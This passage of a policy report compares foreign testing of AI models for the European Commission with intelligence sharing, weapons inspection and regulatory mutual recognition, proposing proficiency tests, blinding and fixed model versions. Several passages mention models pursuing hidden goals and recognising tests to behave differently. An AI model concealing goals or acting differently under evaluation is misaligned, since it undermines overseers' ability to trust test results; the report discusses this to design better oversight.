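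The October 2026 case is less clear. On 12 October, CNN reported that the United States had threatened to suspend intelligence sharing and weapons sales unless Ukraine stopped its strikes on Russian energy sites, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026). Three days later, Livingstone's *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026) reported that some forms of intelligence appeared to have stopped. President Trump said that sharing had continued, but Ukrainian officials described strikes that came without warning, according to KSL's *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says*. The US secretary of state denied any pause, according to Euronews' *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (2026). By 20 October,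 Zelensky said the warnings were arriving again, according to The Irish Times' *US resumes sharing missile intelligence with Ukraine, says Zelenskiy* (2026).

Kyiv's account is more convincing on whether the warnings arrived, since it would know. But it could not easily prove that somebody had withheld them on purpose. An ally that relies on another's access to a model could face the same uncertainty. If a login stopped working, the ally might need days to find out whether the cause was a technical fault or a political decision.

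Partners also hold back intelligence when they dislike how the Americans use it. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered American strikes on them illegal. A month earlier, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services had said that they had become more careful about what they told Washington. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a trend towards greater autonomy among American allies. Neither Britain nor the Netherlands has ended its intelligence relationship with the United States.

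These cuts suggest that a government can usually reduce cooperation without ending it, and that a cut is most effective when it removes something the partner cannot get elsewhere. For UK AISI, that is early access to American models. The White House interrupted this access in September 2026, while the institute's other work with American officials could continue.

### Why the hosts could not check

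Germany owned the equipment at Bad Aibling and employed the people who ran it, but it didn't know why the NSA wanted a particular email address. Without an explanation of each search, owning the site gave it little control. The BND also had a reason not to ask too many questions, because it didn't want to lose the American technology and intelligence it valued. FE probably had the same reason.

In a model test, the prompts and tasks correspond to selectors. Suppose again that UK AISI tests an American model on the Commission's behalf. A British intelligence agency might want to add a few tasks, such as finding flaws in software that another European government uses. There is no evidence that UK AISI has ever added tasks for anyone in this way. But if it did, the Commission might see only an unusually thorough cyber test, and the developer might have no record of the tasks because the Commission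 had told it to switch off its logs.

The Commission could prevent this by requiring a written purpose for every group of tasks before the test begins. It should then compare a random sample of the transcripts with those purposes. At least one of its technical staff should work alongside the British testers, as Australians do at Pine Gap, and have the right to ask about anything. Britain would have to trust that person not to share its test methods with another government.

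Classified tasks would put the Commission in the BND's position, because it might have to accept them without an explanation. It should let UK AISI run them only if someone from the EU side with a security clearance can read them first. The reading would be manageable, since a model test might involve a few hundred tasks, whereas the NSA gave the BND more than eight million selectors.

### Where the comparison with model testing fails

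Companies also took part in the intelligence partnerships, but they had much less at stake. Deutsche Telekom carried other people's messages, and the BND was not investigating the company itself. An AI developer would be handing over its own product, and a bad result could force it off the European market. The developer therefore has more reason than a cable operator to resist, delay or sue.

Once a cable operator has connected the equipment, it can do little to influence the searches, but a developer keeps control of its model during a test. The developer may be a nuisance to the Commission, but it is also a useful witness, since an outsider with its own records might notice misuse that neither government would report. The Commission therefore has good reason to disable the developer's logging only for tasks that really are secret.

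Recent events in Ukraine are closer to the AI case because a company controlled something that an ally needed. H.ua reported that during the October 2026 dispute, SpaceX restricted the terminals of Starshield, its military satellite service, without warning the Ukrainian armed forces. Zelensky believed that SpaceX was responding to a message from the US government. If he was right, the message was the same kind of informal pressure that the White House had put on AI developers in September.

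Test results are also used differently from intelligence. An intelligence service can act on a tip it could never prove in court, for example by watching a suspect more closely. A regulator has to show its evidence to the company it accuses, so the German court's 2016 deference to American secrecy would be hard to justify in a case against a developer. Citizens can also reasonably expect to learn why a regulator left a dangerous model on sale.

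The United States also had a different role in these partnerships than it would have in a British test of an American model for the Commission. In Frankfurt it was the technical partner and gained from keeping the connection open. It would have no such stake in the British test unless Britain and the EU promised it something, such as an early look at the results.

Finally, a model test is short, so the Commission could decide after each one whether to use UK AISI again and on what terms. The BND and the NSA, by contrast, depended on each other every day, which gave each something to lose by objecting to what the other was doing. At Bad Aibling, from 2004 until May 2015, the BND kept using American internet selectors that came with no stated reason.

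## What weapons inspection shows: international access rights and national laboratories

Weapons inspection also separates access from technical work, but under much stricter rules than the intelligence partnerships. An international body has the right to enter a site, and national laboratories analyse much of what its inspectors bring back. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have worked this way since the 1990s. Both organisations control the samples, can use several laboratories and check their work, so neither has to put much trust in any one laboratory.

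UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq from 1991 to 1999, had weaker protections than the IAEA or the OPCW. It depended on member states for experts and eavesdropping equipment, and the United States kept some of the resulting intelligence for itself. Model testers could copy several of the IAEA's and OPCW's protections, although a model is harder to disguise than a sample and much easier to change.

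### How the IAEA analyses a swipe

The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Since 1996 its inspectors have collected environmental samples, because even a well-sealed nuclear process lets tiny amounts of material escape. A few particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its government declared. The analysis has five steps:

1. An inspector brings a packaged sampling kit to the site and wipes a cloth over a surface, as Wagman describes in *Life cycle of a sample*. The inspector swipes various places several times and seals the cloths in bags.
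2. The bags go to the IAEA's clean laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria. A labelling system removes the country and place of collection, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2016).
3. Staff screen the samples for radioactive material and prepare them for distribution, according to *Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples*.
4. National laboratories analyse the coded samples and report what they find.
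5. The IAEA combines the results with everything else it knows about the country and draws a conclusion.

In 2016 the IAEA could choose from 18 accredited laboratories, including some in Russia, the United States, Brazil and Japan. An older paper, *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, counts 25, possibly because it includes laboratories that handle other kinds of sample. It also explains that the IAEA needed these laboratories because its own could analyse no more than 20% of the environmental samples, and the number collected had doubled in a decade to about 600 a year.

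The codes make it hard for a laboratory to protect a friendly country or incriminate a rival. They also limit the damage from a leak, since a measurement means little to someone who doesn't know where the sample came from. An experienced analyst might still guess the origin of an unusual particle.

Because the laboratories don't know where their samples come from, they also can't interpret their own results. In 2003, samples from Iran contained traces of highly enriched uranium, which Iran blamed on contaminated equipment from abroad. Pakistan gave the IAEA centrifuge parts for comparison in 2005, and the analysis largely supported Iran's explanation. A laboratory that had only an anonymous cloth could have identified the uranium but could not have known to ask Pakistan for parts.

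### How the OPCW splits samples and grades laboratories

The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, representatives of the inspected state or site normally take the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors analyse it on the spot if they can. The inspected state may keep a portion, which it can test if it disputes the result.

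OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, a poster from about 2014, describes splitting a sample into eight parts. The inspected state gets one, the inspectors use two on site, and the other five are available for outside laboratories. If a sample leaves the site, at least two laboratories must analyse it. The OPCW's director-general chooses the laboratories, and his staff account for every portion and take back what is left over. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* adds that the organisation does not reveal which laboratory did which job. This makes it harder for a government that dislikes a result to find someone to pressure.

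Some companies allow only a restricted analysis, to protect their trade secrets. The equipment then compares the sample with a limited set of known chemicals, so the inspectors learn less about the company's other products but may fail to identify an unexpected chemical. A developer that allowed only a fixed list of questions would create the same problem for model testers.

*Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (OPCW, 2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026. To qualify, a laboratory must be accredited to an international quality standard, have entered at least three of the last five proficiency tests, and have scored three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent tests. It must normally take a test every calendar year. Four of the 29 were temporarily suspended, evidently those in India, Japan, Poland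 and Romania whose recent grades included Cs or Ds. A suspended laboratory keeps its designation but receives no real samples.

In a proficiency test, each laboratory looks for chemicals that the organisers have added to the samples. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes the task as analysing six samples in 15 days. The test that ended in March 2026 had seven added chemicals and 25 regular participants. The OPCW (2026) graded the participants as follows.

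| Grade | Chemicals identified with sufficient data | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven | 12 |
| B | Six | 8 |
| C | More than the laboratory missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals and still got a D, because its data did not adequately support any of the identifications. This is a sensible way to grade a laboratory whose results might be used to accuse a government of a crime. A laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause in writing before it can enter the next test.

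The OPCW also has governments check each other. A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples for this test and a Spanish one helped evaluate the results. Laboratories from Iran, Russia and the United States all got As. For a 2026 test on biomedical samples, the OPCW (2025) chose a British laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate the results.

The system was tested very publicly in 2018, after somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain's laboratory identified a nerve agent. The OPCW then took its own samples, and its designated laboratories confirmed the British finding. Russia's foreign minister claimed that a Swiss laboratory had also found traces of BZ, a different chemical weapon. The OPCW explained that it had put a chemical used to make BZ into a control sample to check the laboratory's work. The control had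 worked as intended, but the leak of only part of the results confused the public.

### Why the IAEA and Euratom reach separate conclusions

Two inspectorates inspect nuclear plants in the EU. Euratom's inspectors, who work for the European Commission, check that operators use nuclear material as declared. The IAEA checks that governments without nuclear weapons are not making them. In the 1970s the two agreed to cooperate, but for years both sent inspectors to do or watch much of the same work.

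Thorstensen and Chitumbo's *Safeguards in the European Union* describes how wasteful the overlapping inspections by the IAEA and Euratom became. In 1990 the two bodies together took more than 600 samples for analysis when about half would have been enough. They were also developing different video surveillance systems. At one fuel plant, the IAEA alone was spending 650 inspector-days a year.

In April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom signed the New Partnership Approach, which introduced the principle of "one job, one person". One inspector does a task for both bodies, and quality checks allow the other body to rely on the work. They also share equipment, laboratories and training. At ordinary power reactors, Euratom inspectors can install and remove sealed surveillance cameras without an IAEA colleague. A device on each camera records where it has been, and the two bodies review the footage together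 in Luxembourg.

IAEA inspections in these countries fell from about 3,000 inspector-days a year to about 1,200. The closure of two large plants explains part of the fall. Thorstensen and Chitumbo were also IAEA officials describing their own programme. But inspections at one German fuel plant fell from 450 inspector-days to 65, which is hard to explain without a real change in working methods.

The IAEA and Euratom kept their conclusions separate. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told its board in June 1992 that member states would accept a partnership but would not let the Agency delegate its tasks. He insisted that the IAEA have access to all the information it needed to decide for itself. Governments outside Europe could hardly rely on a European body to certify that Europe was keeping its promises. Euratom also has reason to decide separately, because it must enforce European rules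 that the IAEA does not apply.

The arrangement has lasted. IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010) announced further coordination with the Commission, and the European Commission (2025) has since updated Euratom's rules. The Commission therefore has decades of experience in sharing inspections. If UK AISI tested a model for it, the Commission could apply the same principle by letting AISI run each task once and having Commission staff check a random selection. The staff would need all the transcripts to do this, not just those AISI selected.

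### What the United States did through UNSCOM

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. More than 40 countries helped UNSCOM, according to RFE/RL's *U.S., UN Deny New Spying Charges* (1999), and many of its inspectors were experts on loan from governments.

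In January 1999, American officials admitted to part of the spying in an account to the Washington Post, which Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* According to that account, the units hiding Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. In 1996 and 1997, UNSCOM inspectors carried commercial scanners to record these units' coded radio messages, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, had approved the missions. In early 1997 he told members of the Security Council that the missions might also reveal information about Saddam.

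In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic equipment that sent the messages to the NSA by satellite. Only UNSCOM's chairman, by then Richard Butler, and his American deputy could see the results. The NSA supplied partial transcripts instead of the complete ones Israel had supplied. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to the inspections and kept the rest. UNSCOM could not check this, and at one point its officials became so suspicious that the Americans let them inspect the raw material at NSA headquarters.

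The more serious accusation remains unconfirmed. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, writes that the operation supposedly targeted ordinary military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. UN Secretary-General Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing about it. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* would not say whether the United States had hidden the operation from UNSCOM, but said everything it did was to support the inspectors.

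People also disagreed about how Washington used the intelligence. Newspapers reported that it helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. The White House denied using intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to overthrow Saddam, and officials said what they kept had been of little value against his government. Scott Ritter, an inspector who resigned in August 1998, claimed that CIA officers on an inspection team might have organised a coup attempt in 1996, but he did not offer proof of all his claims. Early press accounts also contradicted one another about which agencies were involved, according to an article archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999).

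### Why the inspections in Iraq ended

The order of events suggests that the revelations did not end UNSCOM, although the same article argues that they did. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the American and British air strikes. The detailed reports of spying appeared in January 1999, when UNSCOM no longer had anyone in Iraq.

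Iraq had also obstructed UNSCOM for years and concealed the full extent of its biological weapons programme until 1995. Its officials used code words on the radio, so it may have suspected the eavesdropping. That suspicion could have made Iraq less cooperative, but it can't explain the concealment that led UNSCOM to start eavesdropping.

The Security Council was also divided. The United States and Britain wanted to keep sanctions until Iraq had fully disarmed, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift them and use monitoring to prevent rearmament. Iraq therefore had reason to hope it could get rid of the sanctions without satisfying UNSCOM.

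The spying reports did the most damage to the inspectors' chances of returning. Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that officials and diplomats at the UN doubted the inspection system would survive. Butler, already under attack in the Council, announced in February that he would not seek another term.

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, along the lines a panel of experts had recommended, according to the British Iraq Inquiry. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked for the UN rather than their own governments. Iraq still kept them out until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. If spying had been the main obstacle, they should have got in much sooner. Iraqi obstruction and the split in the Council were probably the main reasons the inspections ended, though the spying made UNSCOM much harder to defend.

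UNSCOM had done its technical work well. The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel Established Pursuant to the Note* (1999) credits it with accounting for 817 of 819 imported missiles and overseeing or confirming the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. Most of the experts on the panel came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so they were partly judging their own work. But after the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks after the Gulf War.

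The panel recommended that intelligence flow only one way, from governments to the inspectors. It also wanted the UN to put more staff on its own payroll, buy equipment independently, and do more analysis in-house. These changes would have made UNSCOM less dependent on Washington but more expensive.

### Testing the testers

Proficiency tests would be the easiest of these safeguards to copy. The international network of AI institutes could train several versions of an open-weight model with hidden abilities or flaws and give its members two weeks to find them. One institute would prepare the versions and another would grade the reports. As in the OPCW's tests, a correct answer without evidence should earn no credit. The Commission could then require an institute to have done well in recent proficiency tests before letting it test on the Commission's behalf.

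Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Organisers should therefore give every institute the same access, so that differences in access don't distort the comparison of their skills.

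False alarms would be harder to grade in AI testing than in chemistry. The OPCW knows what it added to a sample and can check what else is there. An institute that trains a hidden ability into a model doesn't know everything else the model can do, so an unexpected finding could be a mistake or a real discovery. Someone would have to try to reproduce it before marking it wrong.

The OPCW can also suspend four laboratories and still have 25. Few AI institutes can test a frontier model thoroughly, so if UK AISI failed a proficiency test, the Commission might have nobody to replace it. Proficiency tests would still show the Commission which results to doubt, and smaller institutes could use them to prove that they had caught up.

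### Two teams and a fixed version

The OPCW's two-laboratory rule would also suit model testing. UK AISI and a second team could run the same tasks separately and exchange scores only when both had finished. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they should compare success rates over many attempts. A complete second test would be expensive and take up scarce time before a launch, so the Commission could reserve full repeats for results that might lead it to restrict a model. Otherwise, the second team could repeat a small random selection of the tasks.

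Every copy of a model's weights is identical, so a model is in principle easier to divide than a chemical sample. But testers usually reach the model through the developer's servers, and the developer can change or withdraw it. An inspected state keeps part of a chemical sample because the inspectors take the rest away. A developer keeps the original model, so the Commission is the one that needs a reserve copy.

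Holding a copy of the weights would solve this, but it would create another copy that could be stolen. A safer method is for the developer to record a digital fingerprint of the weights before the test, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and keep that version available until any dispute is over. Testers would still need proof that the model answering their questions was the one with the fingerprint, which a secure enclave could provide. Neither the fingerprint nor the enclave would help if the US government ordered the developer to cut off access, as it did in June 2026.

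### Hiding a model's identity

The IAEA's codes are much harder to imitate. A model may give its name when a tester asks. Even if the developer prevented that, testers could recognize the model by its style and typical mistakes, and they would know which companies were about to launch one. The Commission also can't hide the model's identity from testers who need technical information about its safeguards.

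The Commission could hide the model's identity from the people who grade the test results. Staff could remove the names from transcripts, mix in others from older models whose abilities are already known, and send them all to graders who had not run the tests. The older models' transcripts would work like the OPCW's control samples. If the graders scored them wrongly, the Commission would have reason to doubt the other scores. Some graders would recognise a model anyway, but removing the names would make it harder for graders to favour a particular developer.

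The Commission should also hide some testing from the developer, because a company could give official testers a more cautious version than its customers get. For a model already on sale, the Commission could open ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers with those from the official test. For the comparison to be useful, both tests would need the same settings and safeguards. This method can't work before release, when the only accounts are those the developer provides.

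Unlike uranium particles on an inspector's cloth, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Blinding the testers doesn't prevent this. Testers would have to make the tasks look more like ordinary use and treat good behaviour in an obvious test as weak evidence.

### Keeping intelligence agencies out of the test

The chemical weapons treaty protects against the kind of trick the United States allegedly played in Iraq. Inspectors may bring only approved equipment, which the OPCW keeps in its custody and protects against tampering. The inspected state can check the equipment on arrival and refuse anything that doesn't match its description. A skilled agency might still hide an antenna from this check, but it would first have to get access to the equipment while the OPCW held it.

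The equivalent for a model test would be to let the developer check the test code first, as Anthropic did in the secure-enclave trial. If the code contained secrets, an expert acceptable to both sides could examine it instead.

Britain would find it harder to accept a one-way flow of intelligence, in which its agencies told the testers which dangers to look for but got back only the urgent warnings that the Commission had agreed to share. It might reasonably ask for more in return for its staff and secret test methods. If the Commission agreed, it should put the extra access in writing and tell the developer about it before the test. Ekeus warned members of the Security Council about the eavesdropping, but he never had a way to limit what Washington kept.

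## What civil regulators show: relying on a foreign authority's inspections

Aircraft and medicines regulators in the EU and the United States rely on each other for much of their checking, an arrangement called mutual recognition. This can work well, but the US medicines regulator took five years to assess all of its European counterparts. European aviation officials also learned after two Boeing crashes that they had not scrutinized an American-approved aircraft enough.

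Two other arrangements show the limits of such reliance. The US audit regulator wanted to inspect Chinese accounting firms itself, but gained access only after Congress threatened to ban the firms' clients from American stock exchanges. Governments that certify secure computer products accept each other's certificates mainly for the less demanding tests.

### How American approval of an aircraft counts in Europe

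The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) work under a binding treaty, the *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*, which took effect in May 2011. Each side must accept the other's safety findings and approvals on terms set out in the annexes. Each agency must also help the other get "unimpeded access" to the companies it regulates, so the US government has to help European inspectors get access to Boeing, but it has made no similar promise for AI developers.

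The working rules are in FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. The current version took effect in June 2025, according to FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. An American design can reach Europe in three ways:

- **Acceptance.** EASA does no review and issues no approval of its own. This covers minor design changes, most repairs and many parts.
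- **Streamlined validation.** EASA issues its own certificate without any technical work, relying on the FAA's statement that the design meets European rules.
- **Technical validation.** EASA examines parts of the design itself. This covers new aircraft types, and major changes that involve new technology or a subject on EASA's list of safety concerns.

EASA updates its list for large aircraft as technology develops and problems appear in service, and a recent version added multicore processors. But the FAA decides which category an American project belongs to, and in a streamlined case EASA can question that decision only after issuing the certificate. Every year, EASA audits a sample of the approvals it accepted without review. The auditors can use their findings to improve the rules and training, but they should not reopen an approval unless they discover an unsafe design or a breach of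 environmental standards.

### What EASA missed on the 737 MAX

Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA in June 2012 for approval of the first 737 MAX. EASA's engineers concentrated on the new features they knew about, including the engines, wing spoilers and cockpit displays. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately pointed out to them that MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, was new or critical. Both agencies approved the aircraft in March 2017.

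Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases MCAS had reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly forcing the nose down. EASA suspended flights on 12 March, a day before the FAA did. It was entitled to act alone because the treaty lets either side take immediate safety measures as long as it informs the other within 15 days.

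EASA then did the checking it had previously left to others. EASA (2020) put the effort at around 20 experts over about 20 months. They flew the aircraft, ran their own simulator sessions, and audited both Boeing and the supplier of its flight control computers. They also looked well beyond MCAS and found that:

- a failure in one bundle of wires could move the tail's stabilizer without a command from the pilots;
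- some of Boeing's documented results for equipment failures did not match what EASA's pilots saw in the simulator;
- Boeing had not run suitable tests of sensor failures during certain high-precision approaches, which EASA then prohibited;
- Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an autopilot problem within half a second, which EASA raised to one second.

EASA still based part of its assessment of one failure on tests by its partner authorities, because the pandemic limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator.

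EASA has an interest in blaming the information it received, and it might have missed MCAS even in a full review, as the FAA did. But its later findings show that a second team can catch many problems by running its own tests. Such a review is hard to staff, because it took 20 experts 20 months, or about 33 person-years, to examine a single aircraft. The same effort on one model would occupy about half of the AI Office's safety unit.

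According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the treaty had steadily reduced EASA's involvement in projects approved by the FAA, and that EASA would now be more independent. The treaty stayed in place, though, and the current procedures still aim to save work by reducing the importing agency's involvement. Both agencies measure that involvement by recording the hours they spend on technical validation.

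In model testing, a developer could cause a similar problem by describing a new model as a minor update. If UK AISI accepted that description and ran only a short test, the Commission might never learn what had changed. The Commission should write its own list of changes that always require a closer look, such as a new training method or a large rise in cyber skills. It should also question the developer directly.

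### Five years to assess Europe's medicine inspectors

Medicine factories must follow rules on hygiene, record-keeping and quality control, known as good manufacturing practice. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of these factories, but never fully implemented the agreement. According to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023), both sides sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year even though it had a strong record.

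The EU and the US tried again in 2017 with a new annex to their 1998 agreement. This time each side had to assess the other's inspectors first. The EU had only the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to assess, and finished in mid-2017. The FDA insisted on assessing each member state separately, because national inspectorates have some freedom in how they apply EU law.

For each country, FDA staff first watched the EU's internal audit of the inspectorate. The audit used 78 indicators and included a real factory inspection. FDA staff then examined inspection reports, training records and rules on conflicts of interest. USTR's *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices* sets out seven criteria, including legal powers, sufficient resources and the means to act against bad medicines. An inspectorate did not need the same procedures as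 the FDA.

The annex also set deadlines. Reliance could begin only after the FDA had assessed at least eight countries, and the whole annex would lapse if the FDA had not assessed all 28 by 15 July 2019, provided the countries had sent their paperwork on time. The first eight, including Britain, qualified in November 2017. According to the dates in EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the FDA approved the last eight between February and July 2019, finishing with Slovakia on 11 July, four days before the deadline. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that the whole process took five years, which fits the EU's first invitation to watch its audits in September 2014.

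American manufacturers also stood to gain from a quick finish, because European importers could stop retesting batches of American medicines only once the FDA had recognised every member state. The deadline and this reward together probably did more to bring about recognition than the general promise of 1998.

Under the annex, accepting an inspection report means relying on the facts in it. Each regulator still decides how to act on them, so the FDA might issue a warning where a European authority would stop sales. A regulator can reject a report that is inconsistent or conflicts with other evidence. It can ask the local inspectors to go back, and they have 15 days to say whether they will. It can also send its own inspectors, although both sides treat this as an exception. To stay on the list, each European inspectorate must be audited every five to six years, and the FDA may observe the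 audit.

The FDA needed a separate law to share trade secrets. In 2012 Congress allowed it to share certain secrets from factory inspections with foreign governments without asking the company first. The FDA must certify that the foreign government can protect the secrets and get its written commitment to do so. A similar law for CAISI would let it share test results with UK AISI without negotiating each developer's consent, though developers might then share less with CAISI.

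The arrangement proved useful in March 2020, when the pandemic led the FDA to postpone most inspections abroad. The agency could still use reports from European inspectors, while inspections in countries such as India fell behind. Reliance continued after Britain left the EU because a separate agreement between Britain and the United States took effect in January 2021.

Regulators have extended the scope slowly. They added veterinary medicines in 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the authorities responsible for those medicines only in May 2026. Vaccines and products made from human plasma are still excluded. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in other countries, but they decide whether to do so case by case.

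### How the threat of delisting opened Chinese audit files

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever those firms are. Its rules let it rely partly on inspections by a foreign regulator it trusts, but in China it wanted to see the audit files itself.

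Chinese law obstructed US inspections of auditors in China. Rules from 2009 required auditors to keep their working papers for overseas listings inside China, and to get official approval before sending abroad anything that might contain state secrets. A revised securities law that took effect in 2020 barred foreign regulators from investigating directly in China, and anyone there from giving them securities documents without government permission. A 2013 memorandum between the two countries covered requests for documents in particular investigations, but not regular inspections. Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) describes years of negotiation after the memorandum.

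The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which the National Law Review reports President Trump signed on 18 December 2020, changed the bargaining. If the PCAOB could not inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, the company's shares would be banned from American markets, and hundreds of companies faced that ban. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the PCAOB formally found a year later that the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were obstructing it, and it had to reconsider that finding by the end of 2022.

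China signed an agreement with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022. PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) calls it the most detailed the board had ever reached with China. It has three main provisions: the PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, its inspectors can see complete working papers and keep what they need, and they can question the auditors directly. The board's chair, Erica Williams, cautioned that this was complete access "on paper", and credited the 2020 law with sending a strong message (PCAOB).

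The PCAOB then tested the promise by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn to inspect one mainland firm and one Hong Kong firm. In December it withdrew its finding of obstruction. The results, published in May 2023, included serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed. Williams said that such high rates were common in places the board was inspecting for the first time. This suggests that Chinese auditors were not unusually bad, but also that regulators miss many deficiencies when they don't inspect firms themselves.

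The PCAOB inspected again in 2023 and 2024 and did not renew its finding of obstruction. China also dropped a rule that its own regulators should take the lead in on-site inspections. Access still depends on the American threat of a ban. Congress strengthened that threat in December 2022 by shortening the period before a ban from three years to two, and the PCAOB can make a new finding whenever it meets obstruction.

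If the US government stopped a developer from handing over a model, the European Commission could try similar pressure by threatening to restrict the model's sale. This would harm Europe more than Congress's threat to delist Chinese companies harmed the United States. American investors who lost a Chinese share could buy another, but European companies might lose a tool they use every day. The Commission would also be punishing a developer for obeying its own government. Congress did the same to Chinese companies, and it worked because the Chinese government wanted to keep them listed in New York. The Commission's threat would work only if the US government cared as much about the developer's sales in Europe.

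### Why Common Criteria certificates travel only so far

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer gives its product to a licensed laboratory, usually a private one, and a government body in the laboratory's country checks the work and issues a certificate. Other countries that belong to the Common Criteria arrangement recognise the certificate, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the test in every market. The members have agreed that the arrangement is not legally binding.

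Common Criteria had 33 member countries in December 2024, according to its *News and Events*. Many of them, including Jordan and Belgium, which had just joined, accept certificates but do not issue them. A country that wants to issue certificates must first let experts from other members watch it carry out a certification. Experts check again about every five years.

The standard has seven levels of assurance. At level 2, the laboratory tests the product and studies a basic description of its design. At level 4 it also examines source code, and at higher levels it must try increasingly skilled attacks. The German cybersecurity agency BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that the current arrangement, from 2014, recognises only certificates up to level 2 and those that follow requirements the members have agreed for one type of product.

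The previous arrangement, from 2000, went up to level 4. Members kept the arrangement but lowered the limit because they doubted that laboratories in different countries were doing comparable work. The result of an attempted break-in depends on who attempts it, unlike the result of a routine test, which should be much the same anywhere. Governments are also reluctant to share their best methods of attack. A smaller group of European countries recognised higher levels for smart cards and similar devices, for which its laboratories developed attack methods together.

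A member can refuse to recognise even a low-level certificate when the product will be used to protect classified information. The Common Criteria arrangement of 2000 already contained this exception. A government can therefore accept a foreign certificate for a firewall in its tax office but insist on its own test for the same firewall in an intelligence agency.

Model tests also vary in how closely two institutes' results are likely to match. Two competent institutes should get similar scores on a fixed set of cyber challenges if they use the same settings. They may get very different results when their experts spend a week trying to break a model's safeguards. The Commission could start by accepting results from the fixed tests and judge the rest itself.

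### What a recognition agreement for model tests could borrow

In aviation, medicines and computer security, governments confirmed that a partner was competent before relying on it. The Commission could do this with UK AISI by watching it test an open-weight model, reading its past reports and checking its rules on conflicts of interest. This should take months, not the five years the FDA took. The FDA had 28 inspectorates to assess and could handle only two at a time, but it allowed itself at most 70 days for each once it had the translated documents. The Commission would have to assess only one institute, whose documents are already in English.

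The three agreements also limit what a partner must accept, and leave it free to check for itself or stop relying:

| Agreement | Reasons to check again | How a partner can stop relying |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | New technology, a listed safety concern or an unsafe design | Suspend disputed approvals with 30 days' notice, after consultations, or end the treaty with 60 |
| Medicine factories | An inconsistent report, a quality defect or, exceptionally, any other concern | Suspend recognition of one inspectorate, with written reasons |
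| Common Criteria | A higher level of assurance or classified information | Refuse the certificate for that use |

A right to repeat the work is useful only to a regulator with the staff to do it. EASA could re-examine the 737 MAX because it already employed engineers and test pilots who certify European aircraft. If the Commission let British testers do everything, it would soon have nobody who could redo a test it doubted. It should use some of the time it saves to keep a small team in practice.

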